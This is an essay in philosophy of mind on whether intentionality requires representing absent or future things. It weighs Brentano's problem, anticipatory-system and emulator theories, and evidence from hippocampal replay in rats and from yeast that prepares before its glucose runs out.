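# Whether Intentionality Requires Representing What Is Absent, and How Teleosemantics and Enactivism Answer

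## What intentionality is, and three ways its object can be absent

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A belief that it will rain is about the weather, a fear of spiders is directed at spiders, and a sentence on a postcard may be about a holiday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. The term has little to do with doing things on purpose. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes, memories and hatreds.

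People plainly have intentional states. It is much less clear whether a frog, a yeast cell or a thermostat has any, and philosophers disagree about where in nature intentionality begins. One proposal is that it begins only when a system acts on an inner stand-in for something that is not yet there. Most of the vocabulary for testing that proposal comes from a puzzle about absent objects, which the philosopher Franz Brentano brought to the attention of modern philosophers.

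### Brentano's problem

Ordinary physical relations hold only between things that exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar, and one house can be larger than another only if both exist. But a mental state can be directed at something that doesn't exist, as when a reader loves Anna Karenina. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, contrast kicking, which requires something to kick, with the desire to meet Santa Claus.

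In a 1911 appendix to his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, Brentano wrote that whoever thinks must exist, but the object of the thought "need not exist at all". He added the case of denial, which shows the problem more clearly than fictional cases do. Someone who correctly denies that there is a ghost in the attic is thinking of a ghost, and the denial is correct because there is none. Brentano concluded that thinking of something might be only "quasi-relational", a term that describes the difficulty but does little to resolve it.

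Many accounts read this puzzle back into the first edition of 1874, where Brentano said that the mark of the mental is the "intentional inexistence" of an object. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that this is a misreading. In 1874 "inexistence" meant existence *in* the mental act, as a heard sound exists in the hearing of it. It applied to every object of thought, real or fictional, so unicorns posed no special problem. The puzzle arose when Brentano came to accept that thoughts concern things outside the mind, because some of those things do not exist.

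The problem Crane finds in the later Brentano is that three claims cannot all be true: thinking about something is a relation to that thing, a relation requires both of its terms to exist, and people think about things that do not exist. Alexius Meinong, a student of Brentano's, kept the first claim and held that we can be related to non-existent objects. Most analytic philosophers have refused to accept such objects. Edmund Husserl, another student, rejected the first claim. He held that when someone thinks about something that does not exist, the thinker stands in no relation to any object, and there is only an act of thinking with a certain internal character, which philosophers now call its content.

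### Content, error, and borrowed meaning

The content of a state is what it represents as being so, or what it directs its owner to bring about. The content of a state such as a belief determines its correctness conditions, which are the circumstances in which it is accurate. The belief that today is sunny, for example, is correct if today is sunny. Desires and commands have satisfaction conditions instead. A desire for chocolate is satisfied if the person gets chocolate, and until then it is unsatisfied rather than false.

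Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a shopping list. A shopper carries the list, while a detective follows and writes down what goes into the basket. The two lists may contain the same words. The shopper's list has directive content, so if the basket doesn't match it, the mistake is in the shopping. The detective's list has descriptive content, so a mismatch means the list is wrong.

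Misrepresentation occurs when a state with descriptive content is incorrect, as when someone sees a small fox at dusk and believes that a cat is there. Such mistakes are common but hard to account for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses this case against what it calls the crude causal theory, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. If a fox causes the state even once, cats are not its only cause, so on this theory its content must be "a cat or a small fox". The small fox fits that content, so the belief is true. The same reasoning applies to any other apparent mistake, so the theory leaves no room for misrepresentation.

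Any theory of content must therefore allow what a state is about to differ from what causes it. With natural signs, the two cannot differ. Smoke means fire only because fire produces it, and it cannot misrepresent fire, whereas anyone can shout "fire" in a building that is not burning. A compass needle or the mercury in a thermometer carries information in the same way smoke does, so carrying information is not enough for having content.

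Not every failure is a misrepresentation. A heart that stops pumping has failed at its function, but a heart is not about anything. The philosopher Tyler Burge raises a related objection to theories that explain error as biological malfunction. He regards a failure of function as a practical failure and thinks it is a deep mistake to equate that with inaccuracy. A theory that passes the misrepresentation test by identifying a way an organism can malfunction still needs an account of why that malfunction amounts to representing something inaccurately.

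Things that have intentionality also differ in where their content comes from. A signpost has derived intentionality, because it is about a town only because people put it up to direct travellers there. A traveller's belief that the town lies to the north is about the town whether or not anyone interprets it, so on the usual view it has original intentionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes pictures and words with signposts as things whose aboutness derives from minds. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between derived and original intentionality, arguing that natural selection produced the supposedly original kind. Those who keep the distinction accept that an explanation of original intentionality cannot appeal to the purposes of a designer or user, because those purposes are already about something.

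### Being directed at a thing, and having content about it

Many philosophers use "intentionality", "representation" and "content" as if they were one notion. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, calls this the Equivalence Thesis and rejects it. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, likewise distinguishes having a target from having content. A state with content can be evaluated as true, accurate or satisfied. Sentences have both a target and content, and two sentences can share a target but differ in content. For example, "the Morning Star is bright" and "the Evening Star is bright" differ in content, but both are about Venus. Some emotions may have a target but no content, though this is contested.

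The dispute between the theories depends on whether the first property can occur without the second. Those who say it cannot argue from the Venus example. A person can think of Venus as the Morning Star without thinking of it as the Evening Star, so a thought always presents its target in some way, and that way is part of the thought's content. This argument is persuasive for human thought, but less so for a bacterium swimming towards sugar, because the two sides disagree about whether the bacterium is directed at sugar *as* anything.

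Much also depends on how demanding a theorist's definition of "content" is. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, identify two requirements for content in an influential attack on naturalistic theories. The first is that a contentful state can be true or false. The second is that it is intensional (with an *s*), which means that swapping one name for another of the same thing can turn a true report of the state into a false one, as with the two names for Venus. A simple signal inside an animal might meet the first requirement but not the second.

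Schlicht proposes that whole organisms are directed at things through their behavior, while particular states and mechanisms inside them do the representing. A simple creature could then be directed at something without representing it, though Schlicht suggests that it may be limited to targets that exist. Being directed at a centaur would need representational machinery. This fits Brentano's problem. If directedness without content is an ordinary relation between an organism and a thing, both must exist, and the puzzle about missing objects arises only for creatures that can also represent. But a hungry animal digging in an empty burrow is a difficult case for the proposal. Food exists elsewhere, but it is not obvious what existing thing the animal's digging is directed at.

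### Three kinds of absence

The empty burrow shows that the claim "intentionality involves what is absent" is imprecise. It may mean that the object does not exist, that it exists out of reach of the senses, or that it has not happened yet.

The missing object in Brentano's puzzle is absent in the first sense, as Santa Claus is, because it does not exist. Ordinary error is similar. When someone mistakes a fox for a cat, there is no cat where the fox is standing. A theory that makes the possibility of error essential to intentionality requires states that *can* occur when what they represent is not so, but it need not require any creature to think about distant or future things. The person who mistakes the fox for a cat is responding to an animal in full view at that moment.

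Hidden and distant things are absent only from the senses. Sokolowski (2000), in *Introduction to Phenomenology*, uses the example of looking at a cube. Only some of its sides face the viewer, yet the viewer sees a cube, because the experience also includes the other sides, as absent. Sokolowski holds that all experience mixes presence and absence in this way. Even if he is right, the back of the cube is as real as the front, and the viewer has made no mistake. A theory could therefore require this sort of absence without explaining thoughts about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. Past things belong with hidden ones for most purposes. Dinosaurs are long gone, but they left bones, and a causal chain runs from the dinosaurs to people's present thoughts about them.

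Expected and wanted things are different because no such chain runs back from the future. Tomorrow's rain cannot cause today's expectation of rain. Even if future events are as real as present ones, as some philosophers of time believe, they have left no traces to pick up. Whatever makes a present state concern tomorrow must lie in the present or the past, perhaps in regularities the creature has already met or in how it uses the state. A state can be about the future without being in error, since an expectation may come true and a want does not misrepresent anything merely because its object has yet to arrive. In practice the two sorts of absence often occur together, because an expectation that guides action can turn out to be wrong. The dependence is mostly one-way, since a creature could be wrong about what is in front of it without having any expectations.

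In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin (2014) deny that thought about absent things can advance the debate over representation. In their view, whether such thought requires representations depends on whether more basic forms of cognition require them. They are opposing the argument that thought about absent things of any kind must be representational because nothing is present for the creature to respond to. Their objection is strongest for hidden things, where the creature's past dealings with the object might explain its thought without representations. It seems weaker for things that never existed, since the creature has had no dealings with them.

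### Four versions of the question

The proposal that intentionality begins with a stand-in for the not-yet-present concerns the future kind of absence. The stand-in is an anticipatory representation, an internal state that stands in for a situation that has not yet occurred and guides action towards it or away from it. Its supposed connection with intentionality needs to be stated separately for two levels. Full intentionality is what human beliefs and desires have, with concepts and with content that can be true or false. Proto-intentionality is the simplest directedness that might count as intentional at all, in creatures without concepts or language. There are then four different things to ask:

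1. Is representing the not-yet-present necessary for full intentionality?
2. Is it necessary for proto-intentionality?
3. Is it sufficient for either?
4. Is it merely a sign that intentionality is there?

On one reading, the claim that full intentionality requires representing what is absent is almost trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes desires and intentions as having the function of representing states of affairs that are not actual. If a full mind must by definition contain desires, it must represent what is not yet so. Wanting to keep what one has is a partial exception, though the keeping is still in the future. The interesting claim is that *belief* and *perception* also depend on anticipation. A conceivable mind that formed beliefs about the present and the past but expected nothing would refute it.

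The claim about proto-intentionality is stronger, and it implies the claim about full intentionality if full intentionality is built on proto-intentionality. One real creature that is directed at what is in front of it, with no stand-in for what comes next, would refute the claim about proto-intentionality. But it is hard to agree on when a creature is directed in this way, because a defender of the claim can reply that a creature without anticipation is only reacting.

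The claim that representing something absent is sufficient for intentionality is circular if it takes representation for granted, because a state that represents a future situation is already about something. A substantive version of the claim has to describe the stand-in by its causes and its role inside the system, without using words like "represents" or "about". It then has to show that anything fitting that description has intentionality of its own, not only intentionality that an observer attributes to it.

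The claim that anticipation is merely a sign of intentionality is the most modest and the easiest to support. Spots can be a reliable sign of measles even though they aren't the disease itself and a few patients never get them. Evidence that clever animals tend to look ahead supports this modest claim, but by itself it gives no reason to think that looking ahead is what makes their states about anything.

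Two accounts of intentionality compete with the proposal, and neither starts from the future. Teleosemantics holds that a state gets its content from functions, where a trait's function is usually the effect for which selection or learning favoured it in the past. A thing can fail to perform its function, and teleosemanticists expect this to explain how a state can misrepresent what it is about.

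Enactivism grounds directedness in a whole organism's activity of maintaining itself. This activity makes some features of the organism's surroundings good for it and others bad, and enactivists call its responsiveness to this difference sense-making. The radical enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin add that the most basic kind of directedness, which they call Ur-intentionality, has no content and so cannot be true or false.

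## Internal models that stand in for what is not yet there

The idea that minds anticipate events by running a model of them goes back at least to *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), by the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. Craik suggested that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. It can then try out an action on the model and react to a situation before it arises. An engineer does something similar when she checks a bridge design on paper. She translates the bridge into numbers, derives further numbers from them, and translates the result back into a claim about whether the bridge will stand. Craik saw no reason why a nervous system could not do the same, since one physical process can parallel another without resembling it. He mentioned Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like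 the sea but whose output rises and falls as the tides will.

### Rosen's anticipatory systems

Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, made the idea into a definition in his 1985 book *Anticipatory Systems*. An anticipatory system contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings, and it changes its state now in accordance with what the model predicts about a later time. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, gives the usual formal version:

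x(t+1) = F(x(t), x\*(t+1))

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t, and x\*(t+1) is its prediction of its own next state. At least in the systems Chrisley considers, the system arrives at x\* using only what it has at time t, so the future doesn't affect the present, though the formula can make it look otherwise.

Rosen also explained what it takes for one system to model another. Encoding turns observations of a natural system into the terms of a formal one. Inference derives consequences from them by the formal system's own rules, and decoding turns those consequences back into predictions about the natural system. The formal system is a model of the natural one if these predictions match what happens. In one of Rosen's illustrations, a walker who meets a bear on the path leaves at once. The walker is responding to what would probably happen if he stayed, and the sight of the bear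 matters because he bases that prediction on it.

Rosen applied the same account to trees that drop their leaves as the days shorten. Short days don't harm a tree, but they reliably come before the cold, and Rosen attributed the response to a built-in model linking the two. The engineer encodes and decodes, but nobody does so for the tree. If the tree has a model anyway, then so does almost anything that evolution has fitted to a regularity, and having a model no longer separates minds from the rest of nature.

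Chrisley asks what makes an inner state an anticipation. A full answer has to explain why the state is an anticipation and not a memory, which object it concerns, which time it concerns, and what it predicts about that object. For the first of these, he suggests looking at how the state is used. If a state makes someone put out a hand in the right position to catch a ball, it makes sense to call it an anticipation that a ball is coming. Rosen's formula presupposes all four answers, because the asterisk on x\* already means "prediction of". The formula describes what anticipatory systems do, but it cannot show that having such a state is sufficient for being about something.

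### Representation-hungry problems

By the early 1990s roboticists had built machines that moved around competently without an internal model, and some philosophers concluded that cognitive science could do without representations altogether. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing*, replied that the machines had faced only easy problems, in which the surroundings supplied a signal that could drive the behaviour directly. They argued that the real test would be "representation-hungry" problems, where the thing that matters is absent or abstract. An absent target gives off no signal that the creature can use, and the signals from an abstract one are too varied to rely on, as with the pope's belongings, which have no look in common.

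One example comes from macaques. A high-ranking female often decides fights by taking a side, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. Other macaques avoid picking fights with a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped. Nothing in view by then carries the information about the grooming, so it is natural to suppose that something inside the animal does.

Clark and Toribio took their definition of a representational system from the philosopher John Haugeland. Such a system uses a stand-in to coordinate its behaviour with something that is not reliably present, and the stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, objects that the word "representational" in the last condition makes the definition circular.

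He also corrects a common reading of the argument. Degenaar and Myin took it to say that thought about absent things *must* involve representations. Clark and Toribio said only that it prima facie needs them. They allowed that someone might find a representation-free explanation, but said that nobody yet had. Facchin rejects even this weaker challenge because it presupposes that the environment lacks the information these tasks require, which he thinks is generally false. One of his examples of a representation-hungry task is buying beans for tomorrow morning's coffee. The coffee is absent, but much of the task involves shelves and packets that are present.

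The argument also isn't specific to the future. The macaques' problem concerns a past event, and Facchin counts the number 3 as an absent target because numbers send no signals. At most, then, the argument makes representation likely for absent things in general.

### Decoupling and Grush's emulator

Andy Clark and the philosopher Rick Grush next looked for the simplest case of a real stand-in, and in *Towards a cognitive robotics* (1999) they found a candidate in the control of fast arm movements. Their criterion was decoupling, meaning that an inner state counts as a stand-in if it can do its work without a constant physical link to the thing it concerns. Fast reaching seems to call for such a state because the nervous system needs at least 200 to 500 milliseconds (ms) to use signals from the arm, yet people appear to correct a reach within its first 70 ms.

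Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, describes how the brain could manage this. His "emulator" is a forward model, an internal process that takes the present state and a planned action and yields the expected next state. It works in four steps:

1. The motor centres send a command, u(t), to the muscles, and a copy of the same command to the emulator.
2. The emulator combines the copy with its current estimate of the body's state, x'(t), to get the next estimate: x'(t+1) = f(x'(t), u(t)). The function f approximates what the body itself does with that command.
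3. When sensory feedback arrives, the system compares it with the feedback the emulator led it to expect.
4. It then corrects its estimate by some fraction, K, of the difference.

The size of K depends on which source is more reliable. The system relies entirely on its senses when K is 1 and ignores them when K is 0. Grush compares the process to navigation at sea. The crew estimate the ship's position from its last position, its speed and its rudder, then correct the estimate with bearings on landmarks. If the bearings are poor and the sea is calm, they should rely mostly on the calculation.

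Suppose a hand is moving at 50 cm per second and feedback arrives 100 ms late, a shorter delay than the real one. The latest feedback places the hand 20 cm from its starting point, but it has since travelled another 5 cm (50 × 0.1) and is now at 25 cm. A controller that relied on the senses alone would issue the stop command 5 cm too late. The emulator has copies of the commands issued during the delay. If it works in steps of 50 ms, each command adds 2.5 cm to its estimate, which goes from 20 to 22.5 to 25 cm.

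Now suppose sensory feedback had placed the hand at 21 cm at the moment for which the emulator had estimated 20 cm. With K at 0.4, the system adds 0.4 of the 1 cm difference to its estimates, moving the one for that moment to 20.4 cm and the one for the hand's current position to 25.4 cm.

Here the emulator supplies the hand's *present* position, which is hidden because sensory feedback about it has not yet arrived. Delay compensation therefore involves estimating a state before the senses register it, and only sometimes before it occurs. If the emulator runs a step further, it predicts where the hand will be after a command that the muscles have not yet carried out.

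An experiment by Daniel Wolpert and colleagues in 1995, which Grush takes as his main example, provides evidence that people use something like this. Participants moved a hand without seeing it and then estimated where it was. They overestimated how far it had moved, and the error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to one second, then shrank for longer movements. A combination of prediction and sensation explains this rise and fall, though neither does alone, because prediction accumulates error until sensory feedback begins to correct it.

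This is good evidence for prediction but weaker evidence for Craik's kind of model. Grush points out that an emulator could be a large lookup table of past commands and their results, or what he calls an articulated model, whose parts correspond to things like the angle of the elbow and interact as those things do. Either would work for controlling an arm. Grush assumes something closer to the articulated kind and says the question is empirical.

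The same machinery can run offline. If the system sets K to zero and keeps its commands from reaching the muscles, the emulator produces a stream of mock sensations from a movement that never happens. Grush thinks this is what imagining a movement is. On a rival view, imagining a movement is just activity in the motor centres with the muscles disconnected. Grush compares that to a pilot waving her hands and feet with no aircraft or flight simulator and expecting instrument readings.

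Grush also appeals to phantom limbs. Patients whose arm was paralysed for some time before amputation commonly cannot move the phantom, whereas those who lost the arm at once often can. He proposes that the long paralysis retrained the emulator, because every command led to the same sensation. These patients can still plan the movement, so they must lack something else. The neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran described the clinical pattern to Grush in a personal communication, so it carries less weight than the experiment on hand position.

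### Pezzulo's line between minds and adaptive systems

In 2008 the cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo used this sort of machinery to say where minds begin. A merely adaptive system, in his terms, coordinates its actions with its current sensory and bodily state. A true mind builds representations of the non-existent, by which he means what is not yet true, what the animal cannot currently perceive, and what it wants. It also produces them endogenously, which means that current stimuli do not bring them about. Mental activity starts when an organism uses such a representation to select and guide what it does. The argument can be set out like this:

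1. Some animals act for the sake of results that do not yet exist.
2. A result that does not yet exist cannot act on the senses, so current stimuli cannot explain the action.
3. Something inside the animal must therefore stand in for the result, and the animal must be able to produce it unprompted.
4. Guiding one's conduct in this way is what having a mind consists in.

The argument's strength depends on what "for the sake of" means in the first step. It is hard to see how an animal in a situation it has never met could compare two outcomes and pick the one it prefers with nothing inside it corresponding to those outcomes, so here the argument does support necessity. But many creatures bring about useful future results without comparing anything. The tree sheds its leaves in time for winter because short days trigger the response and trees that responded this way survived. A present stimulus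 and a suitable history are enough, so the second step fails. The same may be true of single cells that prepare for a change before it comes, and of systems that act ahead of events through a physical coupling.

Human evidence can be just as ambiguous. Three years later, Pezzulo, in *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*, cited an experiment by David Rosenbaum and colleagues in which people picked up a horizontal cylinder and placed one of its ends on a target. They started with an awkward grip if it let them finish with a comfortable one. Pezzulo infers that they predicted their final posture. Prediction would be useful here and may well have occurred, but a habit formed over a lifetime of handling similar objects could produce the same grip.

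The fourth step is a proposal about how to use the word "mind". Pezzulo's proposal is sensible if minds must have desires and plans, but it doesn't follow that everything without a mind in this sense lacks directedness. The argument bears on full intentionality and leaves open whether a merely adaptive creature has proto-intentionality.

In the 2011 paper, Pezzulo puts the beginning of representation earlier. He argues that forward models evolved for controlling action and already produce a first, practical kind of content while the action is under way, such as the knowledge of a cup's weight that shows in how someone lifts it. Running the same models offline turns this into knowledge that the person can use elsewhere, such as the belief that the cup is half full, which might lead to drinking from it or to buying more wine. On this account representation comes before decoupling, which fits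 poorly with the view that a mind begins only when representations arise without a stimulus, unless the earliest representations belong to creatures without minds. The account also ties content to predictions that can turn out wrong, an idea that other theories develop into an account of content in its own right.

### Deacon: absence without a stand-in

Terrence Deacon, a biological anthropologist, defends a much wider thesis in *Incomplete Nature* (2012). He holds that functions, purposes, meanings and values are all constituted by their relation to something absent. The starch in a seed is there for a seedling that does not exist yet, and a word is about something other than the ink. Deacon calls all such phenomena "ententional" and regards thoughts as a late and complicated case.

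Deacon answers the objection that what is absent cannot do anything. He argues that a system's organisation rules out most of what its parts could otherwise do, and that these excluded possibilities make a physical difference to what happens. In his model case, a set of chemical reactions make one another's catalysts, and a by-product forms a shell around them. The shell depends on the reactions for its material. It also halts them before they use up their ingredients, and keeps the ingredients close enough for the reactions to start again if it breaks.

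García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, defends this account, which Deacon calls teleodynamics. Ordinary self-organising processes run down the conditions that sustain them. García-Valdecasas argues that if several of these processes are linked so that each restrains the others, they form an individual with ends of its own, for which things can go better or worse.

Deacon's thesis does not establish that intentionality begins with representing the absent, because his shell and its reactions contain nothing that stands in for something else, as x\* does in Rosen's formula and x' does in Grush's. If Deacon is right, every intentional phenomenon must be *related* to something absent, but it need not *represent* something absent. Enactivists, who also start from self-maintenance, could accept much of what Deacon says.

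### Sweeps and replays in the rat hippocampus

The best direct evidence that animals produce stand-ins for places they have not yet reached comes from the rat hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular part of its enclosure. By recording many of these cells at once, experimenters can work out the rat's position from the firing alone, though the firing sometimes corresponds to a place other than the rat's current location.

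Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from the CA3 region of the hippocampus while rats ran mazes built from T-shaped choices. When a rat paused to decide, the position decoded from its neural activity swept ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. The sweeps ran ahead of the animal more than behind it, so they looked like possible futures rather than memories of the path just taken. Similar sweeps occurred when rats were recovering from errors. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, later found that as rats approached a fork, the activity switched regularly between the two upcoming paths, about eight times a second.

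A different kind of sequence occurs when rats stand still. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, put four rats in an arena 2 metres square with 36 small wells. In each trial, the rat first had to search for chocolate in an unpredictable well, and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day but moved on the second day. For the first 19 trials of a day, the unpredictable wells never repeated, so each run home joined a start and a goal that the rat had not combined before.

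Pfeiffer and Foster recorded from up to 250 neurons at a time and found between 144 and 373 brief sequences per session that traced a path across the arena. The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 cm and 2 metres. Those that began away from home tended to end at home, and they matched the route the rat was about to take better than the route it had just taken. This was also true for the new combinations of start and goal. When the rat was about to go somewhere else, the sequences matched that route instead, and the home well appeared in them less.

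These sequences are hard to explain as responses to what the rats were sensing, since the rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go. The sequences meet Clark and Grush's criterion much better than an arm movement does. It is less clear whether they guide the rats. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory*, a 2017 modelling paper, notes that the rats typically produced several sequences in different directions before setting off, which suggests a looser connection with the choice.

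Other findings on these replays conflict. According to *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, a 2018 review, Singer and colleagues found that in well-trained rats the replay just before a choice was more likely to trace the correct path than the incorrect one. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a 2026 review, cites work in which replay did not predict the next choice and favoured places where the rat had previously found rewards and places it had not visited lately. On that evidence, replay may serve to maintain and improve what the animal has learned, and affect its choices only later.

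The sweeps that occur while a rat is moving face a more serious difficulty, because alternation between left and right is by itself poor evidence of deliberation. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, simulated a signal that pointed alternately 20 degrees to the left and right of a rat's heading and was unaffected by the maze walls. When they fed it into model place cells and decoded the cells' activity in the standard way, the result looked just like a rat considering one arm and then the other. They then reanalysed recordings from real rats and found the alternation at the choice point, but also on return runs, where the correct choice was fixed, and at corners where the rat could turn only one way. Activity in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus,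 preceded the hippocampal activity. Nakano and colleagues also point out that the sweeps Kay's group recorded did not predict which arm the rat would take.

Sweeps can still carry information about goals. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed 137,651 sweeps from five rats in a maze of raised platforms. A rat waited on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring ones rose, then had to step onto one of them. Because the rats often had to take indirect routes and turned around while waiting, the direction of the goal often differed from the directions they were facing and moving. The sweeps pointed towards the remembered goal more than in either of the other two directions. They did so more strongly before correct choices than before mistakes, although with five animals the statistical support for that difference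 is modest. The direction of a sweep did not correlate with the direction in which the rat moved next.

That last result bears on what the sweeps stand in for. The goal platform exists while the rat is waiting. It is unmarked, and the rat has to remember where it is, but like the back of a cube, it is hidden rather than in the future. A sweep towards it looks more like a representation of a hidden place than of a coming journey. Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences are better evidence of a stand-in for the future, because they trace a route that the rat has yet to run.

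Even there, it is easier to show that internal models are useful than that they are necessary. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) describes a simulated agent that makes better decisions when it can play out possible actions first. But *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals took new routes to a familiar goal while the hippocampus was not functioning. The goal in that study stayed in one place, whereas Pfeiffer and Foster's moved from day to day, so the hippocampus may still be needed when goals change. Other parts of the brain might also represent what lies ahead. Still, an animal can evidently head for a remembered goal by a new route without the hippocampal sequences that provide such vivid evidence for stand-ins.

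### Gallagher's objection

The rats show decoupling most clearly when they are standing still. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, argues that decoupling belongs to activities such as remembering and imagining, and that it is a mistake to look for it in all directed action. His main example is catching a ball. The catcher's fingers take up position a moment before the ball arrives, and Clark and Grush would explain this by an emulator that stands in for a future position of the hand. Gallagher agrees that the process is anticipatory but denies that it is decoupled, because it depends on the current motor command, the latest feedback from the arm and continued sight of the ball. It runs one step ahead of the coming feedback and one step behind the feedback just received, and outside that loop it would no longer help the catcher.

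Clark and Grush had conceded much of this in 1999, when they wrote that the states in basic motor emulation "are not fully decouplable from ongoing environmental input". They could reply that a forward model needs only the *capacity* to run offline, and Grush's account of imagery suggests that the human forward model has this capacity. That is a fair answer for people, but it doesn't cover a creature whose forward model runs only during movement, and such a creature may still be reaching *for* something.

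The philosopher Mark Rowlands tries to save the criterion by weakening it. A catcher who points his fingers up when he should have pointed them down has misrepresented the ball's path. Rowlands holds that this kind of misrepresentation, which happens in the middle of the action, is all the decoupling anyone can reasonably require. Gallagher answers that decoupling is different from misrepresentation, because someone who imagines an action that he should not and will not perform is decoupled from it without misrepresenting it.

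Rowlands's version also gives up what attracted people who think intentionality begins with the future to decoupling. If decoupling is only the possibility of error, it has no special connection with what is not yet there, since we can be wrong about things in full view, such as the ball or the fox taken for a cat. If decoupling means working offline, it does have that connection, but then catching a ball is directed at the ball without being decoupled from it.

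## Anticipation in single cells, and anticipation without a model

Single cells also prepare for events before they happen. Some yeasts start making the enzymes for a second food before they have finished the first, and a gut bacterium prepares for low oxygen in response to warmth alone. These cells have no neurons, so either representing the future requires very little machinery, or preparing for an event is not enough to show that an organism represents it.

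### Sims's continuum

In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, the philosopher Matthew Sims thinks that such cells have a weak form of intentionality. He is replying to Fred Adams, who holds that cognition requires states with conceptual content, such as beliefs, and that bacteria and plants only respond to stimuli. Sims agrees that intentionality is the mark of cognition, but he places states such as beliefs at the strong end of a continuum. The weak end consists of internal dynamics that are directed at a state of the environment the organism hasn't yet encountered and that drive behaviour which helps keep it alive. Sims attributes this directedness to the whole organism, as Schlicht does, but he disagrees with Schlicht in thinking that even the weakest kind has content.

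On this view, content is stronger the further into the future it reaches. Weak content concerns the next minutes or hours and always leads to behaviour. Strong content can concern next year's harvest or events after the thinker's death, can arise with nothing present to prompt it, and may never lead to action. For example, someone in Edinburgh can believe for years that black widow spiders are poisonous, but the belief may not affect their behaviour until they visit Los Angeles.

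Sims gives a rule for the weak end. Suppose A is regularly followed by B, and an organism has learned this, either in its own lifetime or through natural selection on its ancestors. Then whenever it detects A, its internal dynamics are directed at B, and it prepares to use B if B is good for it or to avoid B if B is bad.

Many reflexes seem to fit this rule. For example, people blink when an object looms towards the face, and such looming is regularly followed by a blow. To exclude reflexes, Sims adds the condition that weakly intentional behaviour gives up some stability now to protect the organism's stability later. A reflex corrects a disturbance that has already begun, as shivering does once the body has cooled. Sims's examples of weakly intentional behaviour include the common purslane growing away from neighbouring plants that would otherwise come to shade it.

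He argues that this involves representation. An organism that could only react would do badly in a changing world, so organisms need some way to get from present stimuli to states they haven't encountered, and whatever provides this stands in for those states. He imagines two populations of birds. The Fasts have learned that Mrs Miller's red coat means breadcrumbs and fly down when they see it. The Slows come only when they see the Fasts eating, and get what is left.

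The birds benefit from responding to an early cue, but a bird could simply react to the coat, so the benefit doesn't show that the response requires a stand-in for what comes after the cue. Pezzulo's argument didn't show this either.

Sims also considers a moon that slows as it approaches the farthest point of its orbit and speeds up afterwards. He denies that it anticipates that point, for two reasons. The moon has no internal conditions that it must maintain, and gravity, mass and distance fully explain its slowing, without any learning or adaptation. Both are good reasons, but neither concerns timing. If they exclude the moon, the yeast may count as anticipating because it does have conditions to maintain and its response comes from learning or adaptation.

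### Yeast with two sugars

The main example in Sims's paper is the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* growing on glucose and galactose. Yeast prefers glucose, which represses the genes for using galactose (the GAL genes). In the textbook account, the cells use up the glucose, stop growing for up to several hours, switch on the GAL genes, and resume growing.

Wang, Atolia and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, found that many natural strains start preparing for galactose before the glucose runs out. They grew 43 strains in equal amounts of the two sugars and measured the density of each culture every ten minutes for 44 hours. The delay before full growth on galactose ranged from zero to nine hours. They also gave two strains a fluorescent marker that switches on along with the GAL genes. The marker reached twice its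 resting level 1.7 hours after the glucose ran out in YJM978, which has a long delay, and 3.0 hours before it ran out in BC187, which has a short one.

Sims gives a larger figure, 3.8 hours before the glucose is gone. But in the experiment, 3.8 hours was the largest lead that any of 15 strains had over YJM978, which the team used as a timer because measuring the sugar directly was laborious. YJM978 starts late, so a lead over it doesn't measure the time left before the glucose runs out. Even in three hours, a BC187 cell would divide at least once at the growth rates Wang and colleagues measured, so part of the benefit goes to its descendants.

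Preparing has a drawback, as Sims's condition requires. When the two strains grew together, BC187 fell behind by 0.17 doublings per hour once the glucose was low and its GAL genes were on. After the glucose ran out, it gained 0.38 doublings per hour on its competitor, which was only then switching to galactose. To check that the GAL genes were responsible, the team engineered a laboratory strain to switch them on in response to a hormone that otherwise has no effect on yeast. These cells grew more slowly than unmodified ones in glucose but did better after a sudden move to galactose.

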